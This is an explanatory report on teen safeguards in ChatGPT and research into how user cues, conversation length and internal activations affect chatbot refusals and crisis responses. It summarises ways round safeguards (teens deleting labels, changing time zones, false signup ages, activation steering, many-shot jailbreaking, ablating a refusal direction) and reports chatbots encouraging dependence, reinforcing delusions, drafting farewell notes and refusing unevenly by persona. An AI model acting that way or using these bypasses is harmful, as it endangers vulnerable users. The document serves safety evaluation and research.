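ChatGPT for Teens is a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for certain accounts, not a separate app or model, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that an account enters the mode automatically if the user states an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that the user is under 18.

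The estimate comes from a separate age prediction model. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists inputs including how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, usage patterns over time and the age the user gave. A help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. The prediction can override a date of birth entered at sign-up, and it can change later. When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies the teen protections. Adults who are given these protections by mistake can remove them by sending a live selfie or a photo of an ID to Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account.

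A link to a parent's account gives the parent some control over the teen's account, but OpenAI does not list it among the ways it determines age. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent can block the app at certain hours and may receive an alert if trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating. Either the parent or the teen can end the link at any time, and the parent receives a notice if the teen does.

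ChatGPT's main content safeguard for teens is a setting, on by default, that makes the model more cautious about graphic violence, risky viral challenges, unhealthy dieting and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explains that teens cannot turn it off, but a linked parent may be able to. OpenAI's rules also prohibit the model from using romantic language with minors, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings.

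### The Common Sense Media assessment

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts between July 13 and August 17, 2026. After the launch, the institute confirmed that its accounts were in the new mode and repeated the prompts between August 25 and September 28. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts. On October 7, the institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

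The largest part of the assessment used 390 different prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Testers recorded which kinds of help each answer mentioned, and a panel of clinicians separately rated the answers for quality. The table shows the results for those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

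| The answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* gives 95% as the institute's minimum for detecting clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT fell below that minimum in three of the five areas the institute treats as most severe: suicide and self-harm, impaired reality (psychosis and mania) and disordered eating. The institute decides the overall rating by judging how severe and how likely each harm is, rather than averaging, so failures in one of these areas can determine the rating even if the product does well elsewhere.

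ChatGPT refused every prompt that asked for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The clinicians judged much of what it wrote in crisis conversations to be sound, and better than before in some areas.

Other protections failed in both rounds. ChatGPT still wrote to teens as a friend would. When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." In violent roleplay, it sometimes announced a limit and then continued the scene.

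Some results got worse. Before the launch, almost all answers to the 201 crisis prompts contained a question, often a check on the user's safety, but afterward only 13% did. The answers became about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade on matched prompts. With the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT completed all 80 homework assignments, up from about 80% before, though it now usually suggested tutoring first.

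The assessment cannot show that the new mode caused these changes, because the two rounds took place weeks apart and, as the institute acknowledges, OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between. The institute also did not calculate agreement between its raters. More importantly, the published results compare teen accounts before and after the launch rather than with adult accounts, so they do not isolate the effect of age. Teens who gave their age already had extra safeguards in July. The institute's closest comparison to a matched pair was between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, and it detected no meaningful difference.

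The crisis results also suggest that ChatGPT's referrals depend heavily on the topic. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, yet ChatGPT offered a resource in response to 27 of them (90%), compared with 74% of prompts that did warrant one. The comparison is imperfect because the institute does not specify which resources ChatGPT offered for ADHD, and suggesting a doctor would often be reasonable.

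### The dispute over parental alerts

The institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and held conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. No parent received an alert. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Eric Porterfield objected that a new link takes several hours to become active and that the researchers had not waited long enough. OpenAI had told the institute the delay was about three hours. The institute found that some of its links had been in place for longer than that and some for less time, and it stood by its conclusion.

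Given OpenAI's objection, the accounts with newer links are not evidence that detection failed. The accounts with older links still count against the feature, but the institute has not published how many there are. The institute's explanation, that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than the severity of a disclosure, has less support. It rests on four alerts, all on accounts that testers had used for weeks. Besides having more history, those accounts had older links and had received hundreds more crisis prompts, each of which was another chance to trigger an alert.

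Like OpenAI, the institute has a commercial connection to the industry. Tech Policy Press reports that the institute's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, though the institute says that it alone controls its results.

### Account-level and inferred cues

An *account-level cue* is a fact stored with the account, such as a label marking the user as a teen, that software can apply to every conversation. An *inferred cue* is something the model infers from the text, such as the user's age from a mention of middle school. Age prediction uses both, because a model infers the user's age from behavior and the result becomes a label that changes how ChatGPT treats the user.

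The most serious account-level failure occurred on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle school homework, and some said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged this age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved into the teen mode. However, seven days may have been too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns, and OpenAI's help page gives neither error rates nor a typical delay.

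Two other account-level failures occurred even though parents had set the controls correctly and the model made no wrong judgment. A parent can schedule hours in which new chats start in tutoring mode, but the schedule works by adding a label to the teen's message, and the teen can delete the label. A parent can also block the app during set hours, but a teen can get around the block by changing the device's time zone.

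The missed crisis referrals were failures to respond to inferred cues. The accounts were labeled correctly, but the model still had to recognize that a message described an emergency. The limits on romance show the same division between explicit and inferred cues. ChatGPT refused open requests for romantic roleplay, but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner. In another conversation, a tester described signs of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it also recommended talking to an adult. A user can thus withdraw an inferred cue with one message. Distress that builds up over many messages is even harder to recognize.

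Parental alerts depend on both kinds of cue. The accounts must be actively linked, and OpenAI's systems and reviewers must recognize the danger. Either failure can prevent an alert, which is why the dispute over linking times matters.

When the cue is a teen account, OpenAI has already decided that age matters, and the model only has to follow stricter rules. ChatGPT's refusals of sexual roleplay on these accounts are therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a user who merely sounds 13.

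### Personal traits and refusals in GPT-3.5

Before developers built teen modes of this kind, researchers tested whether a model changes its refusals on its own when it learns something about the user. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, studied GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They began each conversation with a short introduction, such as a greeting from a fan of the Minnesota Vikings, followed by a sensitive request.

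ChatGPT itself wrote the introductions, five for each identity. The identities covered two political camps, two genders, four ethnic groups, three age ranges and every team in the National Football League. The requests asked for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests, or for left-leaning or right-leaning political arguments and policies. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused for at least one but not all of 22 trial personas. They sent more than 225,000 requests and used GPT-4o to label the refusals, counting a polite change of subject as a refusal.

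The persona's politics had a large effect on how often GPT-3.5 refused political requests. It refused conservative requests 44% of the time for conservative personas and 76% for liberal ones. It refused liberal requests 68% of the time for conservative personas and 40% for liberal ones. Li and colleagues call this *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to match the user's views. The persona's politics had no significant effect on how often the model refused requests for restricted information (p = 0.18).

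Refusals also varied with the persona's demographic traits. GPT-3.5 refused requests for restricted information more often for women than for men, and least often for the oldest group. Asian-American personas received the most refusals across all types of request. Teenage personas had more right-wing requests refused, but the model rarely gave them the stock apologies and more often steered them gently toward another subject.

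These demographic results are less certain than the political ones. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, refusals of restricted information differed significantly between the sets. Details of wording can therefore produce the kind of differences that the study attributes to age, gender or ethnicity. Refusals of political requests did not differ significantly between such sets. The study also selected borderline requests, so small influences change the percentages much more than they would for a typical request.

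To test whether the model inferred politics from other traits, Li and colleagues calculated a score for each group of personas. For every persona, they listed the refusal rate for each request and compared this list with the average lists for conservative and liberal personas:

conservatism = average of [correlation with conservatives − correlation with liberals]

A positive score means that GPT-3.5's refusals for a group were more like its refusals for conservatives. Even when users did not state their politics, scores followed American voting patterns, rising with age and, among ethnic groups, being highest for White personas and lowest for Black personas. For football teams, the score also correlated with how Republican a team's real fans were (ρ = 0.42, p = 0.02).

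The result in the study's title, that Los Angeles Chargers fans received more refusals across request types, is harder to interpret because one of the league's 32 teams had to have the highest refusal rate, and each team had only five introductions. The correlation across all the teams is better evidence.

### A model's internal picture of the user

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, altered the model's internal representation of the user. They worked mainly with Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023. Because it refused every request in a standard set of harmful requests, they had another language model reword the requests to be less blatant and tested 100 of the reworded versions. Without intervention, Llama 2 answered 39% of these.

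The researchers then presented the model with a user who was curious, altruistic, law-abiding or averse to power, or who had the opposite of one of these traits. In one condition they placed about 100 statements expressing the trait before the request. In the other they *steered* the model by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one from them. They derived the direction for selfishness, for example, from "yes" and "no" answers to questions about selfish attitudes. Subtracting it should make the model treat the user as unselfish.

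Statements about the user in the prompt mostly made the model more careful. Most antisocial descriptions made it answer less often, and among the prosocial ones, only curiosity made it answer significantly more often. These descriptions also tended to make it refuse harmless requests, much as the ordinary bio did in Yildirim's experiment. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model treated users as less trustworthy when they proclaimed their own virtue.

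Steering had a larger and more selective effect. Subtracting the selfishness direction at the 13th of 40 layers raised the response rate from 39% to 52%, with little effect on the harmless requests. Steering directly against refusal raised it only to about 42%, so changing the model's assessment of the user affected its answers more than this attempt to change refusal itself.

To find out why, the researchers transferred activations from a steered run into a new prompt that asked the model to describe the user's motives. When selfishness had been subtracted, the model described the motives more charitably. For example, it described a request for misinformation about a current event as an exercise in critical thinking. It also gave "good" a higher probability relative to "bad" as a description of the motives. This suggests that the user's apparent character affects how the model interprets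 the request, which in turn affects whether it refuses.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The 52% figure comes from the most effective of many combinations of trait and layer, tested on only 100 requests, so it probably overstates what a new test would find. Human raters agreed only modestly on which answers were harmful (Krippendorff's α = 0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the rating counted mere willingness to answer. The researchers did only a preliminary check on a second model.

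GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are now far behind the models people use, so these percentages are historical. More recent experiments by Yildirim and by Guo and colleagues support the broader finding. But those experiments did not vary politics, ethnicity or football teams, so they cannot show whether current models share GPT-3.5's particular biases.

### Relevant and irrelevant traits

A user's youth is relevant to a question about alcohol or extreme dieting, since a teenager may be more likely to act on the answer and may suffer more from it. Support for the Chargers is irrelevant to a question about how people cheat on tests. This difference partly supports the view that a model is exercising judgment when it reacts to age but only matching patterns when it reacts to a football team.

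But fans of different football teams do differ in their politics, so GPT-3.5's inference from a user's team was roughly correct. Letting that inference affect its refusals was unjustified, because an argument for gun control is no more harmful when a conservative asks for it, even one who has stated their politics outright. Refusals that depend on an irrelevant trait therefore show that the model has a poor rule for refusing, but they do not show that its understanding of the user is shallow.

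Even a trait that can justify caution, such as age, can lead to unjustified refusals. GPT-3.5 refused more right-wing requests from teenage personas, and Li and colleagues suggest that it associated youth with liberal views. If so, the model treated age as a sign of political views rather than vulnerability. As with a disclosure of depression, a better test of whether the caution is justified is which requests the model treats differently. Age should increase caution about alcohol, dieting and sexual content, but not about arguments over taxes. It should also matter more at 13 than at 17, a difference that the institute could not detect in ChatGPT.

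Ghandeharioun and colleagues take the stricter position that a model's decision to answer a dangerous request should not depend on the user's attributes. This is persuasive for requests that threaten other people, such as requests for identity theft instructions, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the user seems altruistic. It is less persuasive when the user is the person at risk, because a rule that ignored age would either limit adults to answers suitable for a 13-year-old or give 13-year-olds answers meant for adults.

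### How easily a user can change identity

A user can change the identity a model infers by typing a different introduction. In GPT-3.5, this changed refusal rates for some political requests by more than 30 percentage points. Claims about purpose can also affect refusals. In August 2025, PBS reported on a study in which researchers got around ChatGPT's refusals by claiming the information was for a presentation or a friend. But favorable claims do not always help, as Llama 2's response to self-declared altruists shows. Steering is far more effective but requires access to a model's activations, which users of a hosted chatbot do not have.

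An account-level identity is harder to change mid-conversation but easy to falsify at signup. ChatGPT asked the institute's testers for an age when they created accounts but never asked for proof. A 13-year-old who enters 19 therefore starts in the adult mode and stays there unless age prediction intervenes. At the launch, Torney and Radesky also asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects logged-out teens, who have no account to label.

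Age verification is mainly a way for adults to leave the teen mode, which requires a selfie or an ID. Teens in the adult mode can stay there without verifying their age. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, if OpenAI's systems wrongly conclude that a teen has turned 18, the protections end after about a week's notice unless the teen verifies their age, which a parent cannot do for them.

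The incentives to lie are similarly lopsided. A 13-year-old who wants fewer restrictions has a reason to claim to be 19, but few 19-year-olds have a reason to claim to be 13. A claim that leads to more caution is therefore more credible than one that leads to less, and a system could accept the first without proof while asking for evidence of the second. OpenAI accepts an age under 18 without proof when a user enters it at sign-up, but stating such an age in a chat did not activate the teen mode on the institute's adult accounts.

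## Distress that emerges over a long conversation

A chatbot's caution can also fail when nobody is trying to get around it. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. It wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over many messages. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but much later in the same conversation give an answer the safeguards should have prevented.

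On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility. A year later, Axios' *Study* reported that OpenAI, Google and other companies faced multiple lawsuits over suicides that followed conversations with AI systems, and that Florida had also sued OpenAI.

OpenAI also described cues that ChatGPT could miss because they did not sound like distress. For example, a user might say enthusiastically that two nights without sleep have made them invincible and able to drive around the clock. ChatGPT might mistake this for playfulness and encourage it by asking curious questions. A person in the early stages of mania may write like this without using any alarming words.

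### Carrying warning signs forward

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to connect a request with signs of distress from earlier in the conversation (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A question that looks ordinary alone can mean something else after an hour of talk about hopelessness. In that case, the model should calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest a safer alternative. The conversation's history is then evidence about the request, just as a disclosure of depression is evidence about a question on drug doses.

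That training does not help when the user opens a new chat, because the earlier signs are no longer in the text the model reads. OpenAI therefore introduced *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a separate model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how long to take it into account.

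A summary stores what the model inferred, much like the label on a teen account. The inference then lasts longer than it would within one chat, as do any errors in it. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that ordinary personal memories can make a model more willing to answer harmful questions. Safety summaries are also memories, but OpenAI selected them and trained the model to use them for the opposite purpose.

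OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and counted how often the model gave the intended safe response. The table shows the reported improvements.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk emerges within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Risk emerges across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gave no starting rates and did not specify whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A relative gain of 50% could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30% of conversations, leaving seven in ten without one, or from 60% to 90%, leaving one in ten.

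The earlier version of ChatGPT must have failed in at least a third of the long self-harm conversations, whether the 50% gain was relative or in percentage points. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a relative gain of 50% requires a starting rate of 67% or less, and a gain of 50 points requires one of 50% or less. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so this is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use.

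The results also don't show how much unnecessary caution the changes caused. OpenAI found that answers in everyday chats remained broadly comparable and that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without summaries, but unnecessary caution is easier to avoid in everyday chats. A harder test would follow people who mentioned suicidal thoughts last week and now want help with a cover letter or a question about a friend's medication. Without refusal rates for such users, we can't tell whether the gains came from distinguishing risky requests from harmless ones more accurately, refusing more readily, or both.

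### Whether length itself weakens detection

OpenAI's account suggests that safeguards weaken because a conversation is long. But long conversations also differ from short ones in content. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and content in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They took 400 clinician-checked statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, and inserted them at different points, up to 200 speaker turns deep, in five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then classified each statement as suicidal or not. The researchers preregistered the study and collected 1.4 million answers from the models.

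They measured accuracy with the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of suicidal statements correctly flagged, FP the number of other statements wrongly flagged, and FN the number of suicidal statements missed. If half of the 400 statements were suicidal and a reader flagged 172 of them, along with 28 of the rest, F1 would be 344 / (344 + 28 + 28), or 0.86. The clinicians' mean F1 was 0.86 both at the start of a transcript and after 200 turns.

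Scores fell in every model family as conversations got longer. Larger and newer models did better but also declined. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. The clinicians' advantage was that their scores were more stable. A company that tested a model only on short prompts would overestimate how well it detects suicidal statements later in a conversation.

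Kalinich and colleagues then tested the 12 best models in conversations of up to 1,500 turns. F1 changed with the content of the preceding conversation, not length alone, and fell furthest when that content was adversarial. In the therapy transcripts, restating the task instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 and recovered 89% of the loss. In material labeled MSJ, presumably short for many-shot jailbreaking (a long run of examples in which a model obeys harmful requests), restating them raised F1 by 0.08 and recovered only 38%. These figures imply original losses of roughly 0.13 and 0.21.

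The recovery in the therapy transcripts suggests that the models could still recognize a suicidal statement but were no longer fully following the instruction to look for one. If so, a developer might restore much of a chatbot's attention to such statements by repeating its safety instructions at intervals. The adversarial material had a more lasting effect, since a reminder reversed less than half of it.

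A real chatbot has a harder task than these models did, because it must notice a warning sign while helping with something else, without being told to classify the next message. The inserted statements were also complete in themselves, whereas distress may become visible only when several messages are read together. F1 combines misses with false alarms, so a decline doesn't show which became more common. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, that a transcript supplied as text differs from a live chat in where information appears, how concentrated it is, and whether the model's own earlier replies are present.

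### How risk builds up between user and chatbot

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines live conversations in which each side responds to the other. A language model played users who each had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or relying on the chatbot emotionally. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten turns. The simulated users were told not to ask directly for steps toward self-harm, violence or crime.

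Another model rated each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior. The ratings rose over the course of conversations, most steeply for users with mania and psychosis. The researchers attribute much of this to *vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops*, in which a response that would help most people strengthens the mechanism behind a particular user's illness. For example, agreement can entrench a delusion, and warmth can make someone who fears abandonment more dependent. Simulated users without a mental illness, who pursued the same six aims, received significantly less concerning replies.

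The rise over turns does not isolate the effect of length either, because the simulated users had instructions to draw out a failure and their messages probably became more pointed as they went on. In one of two further experiments that help to separate these causes, the researchers took the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more, replaced the user message before it with a calmer version and had the chatbot answer again. The new reply was far less concerning, so the user's latest message had a strong immediate effect.

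In the other experiment, they left the user's message alone and replaced the concerning reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply was also safer. Over five further turns, its ratings stayed about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the unchanged conversation, with no significant sign of fading. The effect is modest, but it shows that a chatbot's own replies are part of the context that shapes its later ones. Similarly, Qi and colleagues found that starting an answer with a few harmful words led safety-trained models to continue harmfully.

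Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely avoided escalation, averaging 1.02, almost the lowest possible rating. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Because Claude models had played the user and the judge, the researchers repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9, still the lowest of any model. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok models.

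The ratings are not very precise. Clinicians' scores for individual replies correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49, and two clinicians' scores for the same reply correlated at 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a clinician, but clinicians often disagree on these ratings. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, also cautions that a deliberate stress test cannot measure how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use.

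### Scores for single messages and for conversations

Sonnet 4.5 looks less impressive in Anthropic's own tests. After releasing Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic published results for suicide and self-harm in a post on user wellbeing. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of three models responded appropriately.

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Multi-turn conversation | Continuing a real conversation |
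|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |

The three models score nearly the same on single messages, but in conversations Opus 4.5 scores 30 points higher than its predecessor. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that fixed prompts lose their value as a test once developers train on them, which is a reason to distrust high scores on such prompts in general.

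The single-message and multi-turn tests have different standards, so the drop from 98.6% to 86% doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length on Opus 4.5. The single-message figure covers only situations of clear risk, while the multi-turn test includes situations of varying severity and has more requirements, such as asking clarifying questions and offering resources without being overbearing. A model can therefore lose points in a conversation without saying anything dangerous. This may also explain why Sonnet 4.5 scored 78% on the multi-turn test but did almost perfectly in the simulations of Weilnhammer and colleagues, who rated concerning behavior.

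For the last column, Anthropic took real conversations with older Claude models that users had shared through a feedback button. The older models had sometimes responded badly, and the newer model had to continue as though it had written their replies. Opus 4.5 recovered in 91% of cases. In a similar test using conversations in which an older model might have flattered or indulged the user, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the difference to training that made Haiku push back more, sometimes to a degree that users found excessive. Opus 4.5 could evidently correct course when the subject was suicide, but seldom when the problem was too much agreement. That weakness matters for distress too, because agreement drives many of the loops that Weilnhammer and colleagues describe.

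These scores describe Anthropic's models of late 2025, not its current service, because Anthropic ran the tests without the instructions Claude normally receives on its website and has since released newer models.

Independent tests also show a difference between single messages and conversations. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with a checklist of what a good reply should contain. Across 25 models, replies met 74.2% of the weighted criteria after a single message and 68.5% in longer exchanges. Nearly all the longer exchanges had just three user messages, and the judges scored only the last reply. The gap therefore appears well before a conversation becomes long, although differences between the scenarios may account for some of it.

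Rein and colleagues have only 20 transcripts of truly long conversations, each about 40 exchanges between testers and one small Google model. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often excessive agreement with the user. The testers were trying to provoke failures. The labels apply to whole conversations, so we can't tell from them when the model first went wrong. The researchers also asked clinicians to label safety turn by turn, but those labels were too inconsistent to use.

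Distress is also harder to detect when users express it indirectly. The company mpathic tested six leading models on 300 clinician-designed role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, the models handled explicit risk better than subtle signs. They did worse still on eating disorders, where the warning signs were often talk about discipline, fitness or healthy eating. Leading AI companies pay mpathic to improve their models, so it has an interest in finding problems it can fix.

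### Missed cues and cues that change too little

Some of these failures occur because the model does not detect the distress. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model in *DistressBench*, met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognizing a crisis, while the best model on that measure met 93.3%. In other cases, the model detects the distress and responds to it in some way, but still gives an answer that does not fit the situation.

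In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published evidence of both. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 artificial users in crisis and 77 variants of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. The users were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and many were deliberately difficult cases. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviors that more than 30 clinical experts helped define. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make the artificial users write more like real ones.

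Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with a story about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user. In the few cases where they helped someone prepare for death, the help was often with writing, such as a farewell note.

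Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task." Failure to detect distress explains some of the cases, but the study also found that helpful and harmful behavior increasingly appeared in the same response. A model might urge the user to seek support and then supply the writing the user had asked for. This is an improvement over older models, which more often gave the harmful material without expressing concern, but a user in danger still receives the material.

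Such a reply fits what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. Training rewards a model for completing tasks and for expressing concern, and a reply that does both can satisfy each objective separately. In some products, the expression of concern and the completed task may come from different software. Anthropic runs a small separate model on its website that detects possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and displays a banner with sources of help. The banner can appear while Claude continues the story. Transluce found that, apart from such banners, models were not generally safer in consumer apps than when developers accessed them directly.

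A hotline number in a response is weak evidence that the model detected the user's distress, because the topic alone may have triggered it. A more informative test would be to send the same request for a story about suicide with and without earlier signs that the writer is in danger. If the hotline appears in both conversations, the model is reacting to the topic. If it appears only in the conversation with warning signs, but the story is the same in both, the signs affected whether the model expressed concern but not whether it helped.

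Refusing every such story would be a poor solution, because novelists write about suicide, and so do people who have survived an attempt or lost someone. Transluce classes this kind of writing as a gray area for that reason. The response should depend on the request and the earlier messages taken together.

*DistressBench* measures how often models recognize a crisis but fail to act adequately. In 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it omitted at least one recommended step for connecting the user with help. In most of these cases, the model offered help that was too general or incomplete by the clinicians' standards. In 18% of the deficient cases (about 6% of all recognized crises), the last reply offered no route to human help, and in 5.5% (about 2% of all recognized crises), the model had offered none at any point.

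The right remedy depends on whether the model fails to detect distress or detects it and fails to act on it. Safety summaries, repeated instructions and training on gradual risk all make detection more likely, but they do little for a model that detects distress and still writes the farewell note. Other researchers have also measured this gap inside models, where a signal of harm can be present without a refusal. A model with this gap needs training that makes warning signs change which requests it fulfills. Tests also need to check whether the model wrote the note, since a test that only counts hotline numbers would pass a reply containing both.

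### Withdrawing from the user

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026) tested OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model, and found that it became less likely to invite users to keep talking as they gave more signs of suicide risk over several turns. Recommended clinical practice is the opposite, and the researchers warn that users may feel dismissed or abandoned just when they disclose the most. The study tested only this model, so applying the result to commercial chatbots is conjecture. There is a partial parallel in ChatGPT's teen accounts, where far fewer answers to crisis prompts contained a question after the new mode began.

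A model that withdraws is responding to the cue, and it withdraws more as signs of distress accumulate. It would look successful on many safety tests because it says nothing harmful. In *DistressBench*, the median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those for not moralizing, but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation (actively trying to calm the crisis). The best model met 74.6% of the de-escalation criteria, so current technology allows considerably more than most models achieve.

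Rein and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge crisis safety by the care a model provides rather than by what it declines to write. Anthropic's multi-turn test partly does this by penalizing excessive refusal as well as excessive disclosure. This matters especially when training models on risk that builds up over time. If developers reward a model for growing more cautious with each warning sign, but measure caution only by the absence of harmful content, the model will earn the same reward for ending the conversation as for staying and helping.

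## The direction inside the network that controls refusal

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also change its activations while it reads a prompt and check whether it still refuses. Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues did this with 13 chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Removing one direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If one direction controls refusal, cues as different as a disclosure of depression and a violent verb may both act through it.

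### Finding the direction and testing it

Arditi and colleagues began with 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, such as a request to describe two benefits of going to college. They ran each model on all of them and recorded its activations at every layer for each of the marker tokens between the instruction and the model's answer. Then they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

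r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Averaging tends to cancel out features that vary from one instruction to the next, leaving the systematic difference between the groups. Each combination of layer and token gives its own r. The researchers chose the r whose removal reduced refusals most on a further 32 harmful instructions, provided that removing it barely changed the model's behavior on harmless ones. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the first word of a stock apology.

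A direction found in this way might predict refusal without causing it, so the researchers tested it with two interventions. To find out whether the direction is *necessary* for refusal, they removed it from every activation, at every layer and token. If h is an activation and r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h' = h − (h·r̂)r̂

The product h·r̂ measures how far h lies along the direction. Subtracting that multiple of r̂ from h sets this component to zero and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. Researchers call this *directional ablation*. They also tested whether the direction is sufficient to cause refusal by adding r to the activations at one layer while the model processed a harmless request.

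Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful instructions average (5, 4) and the harmless ones (2, 0). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request at (6, 3) lies 6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 6 units along the direction. Ablation moves it to

(6, 3) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, −1.8)

which lies 0 units along the direction. A harmless request at (3, −1) lies only 1 unit along it, so ablation moves that request much less, to the same point. Adding r instead moves the harmless request to (6, 3), exactly where the harmful one was. The two requests coincide in this example because they differ only along r. In a real network they would differ in many other ways too, and neither intervention directly changes those.

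The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with ten categories of misuse. The researchers had not used these requests to find the direction. The models refused nearly all of them without intervention, but when the researchers removed the direction, refusals fell sharply and the models gave unsafe answers.

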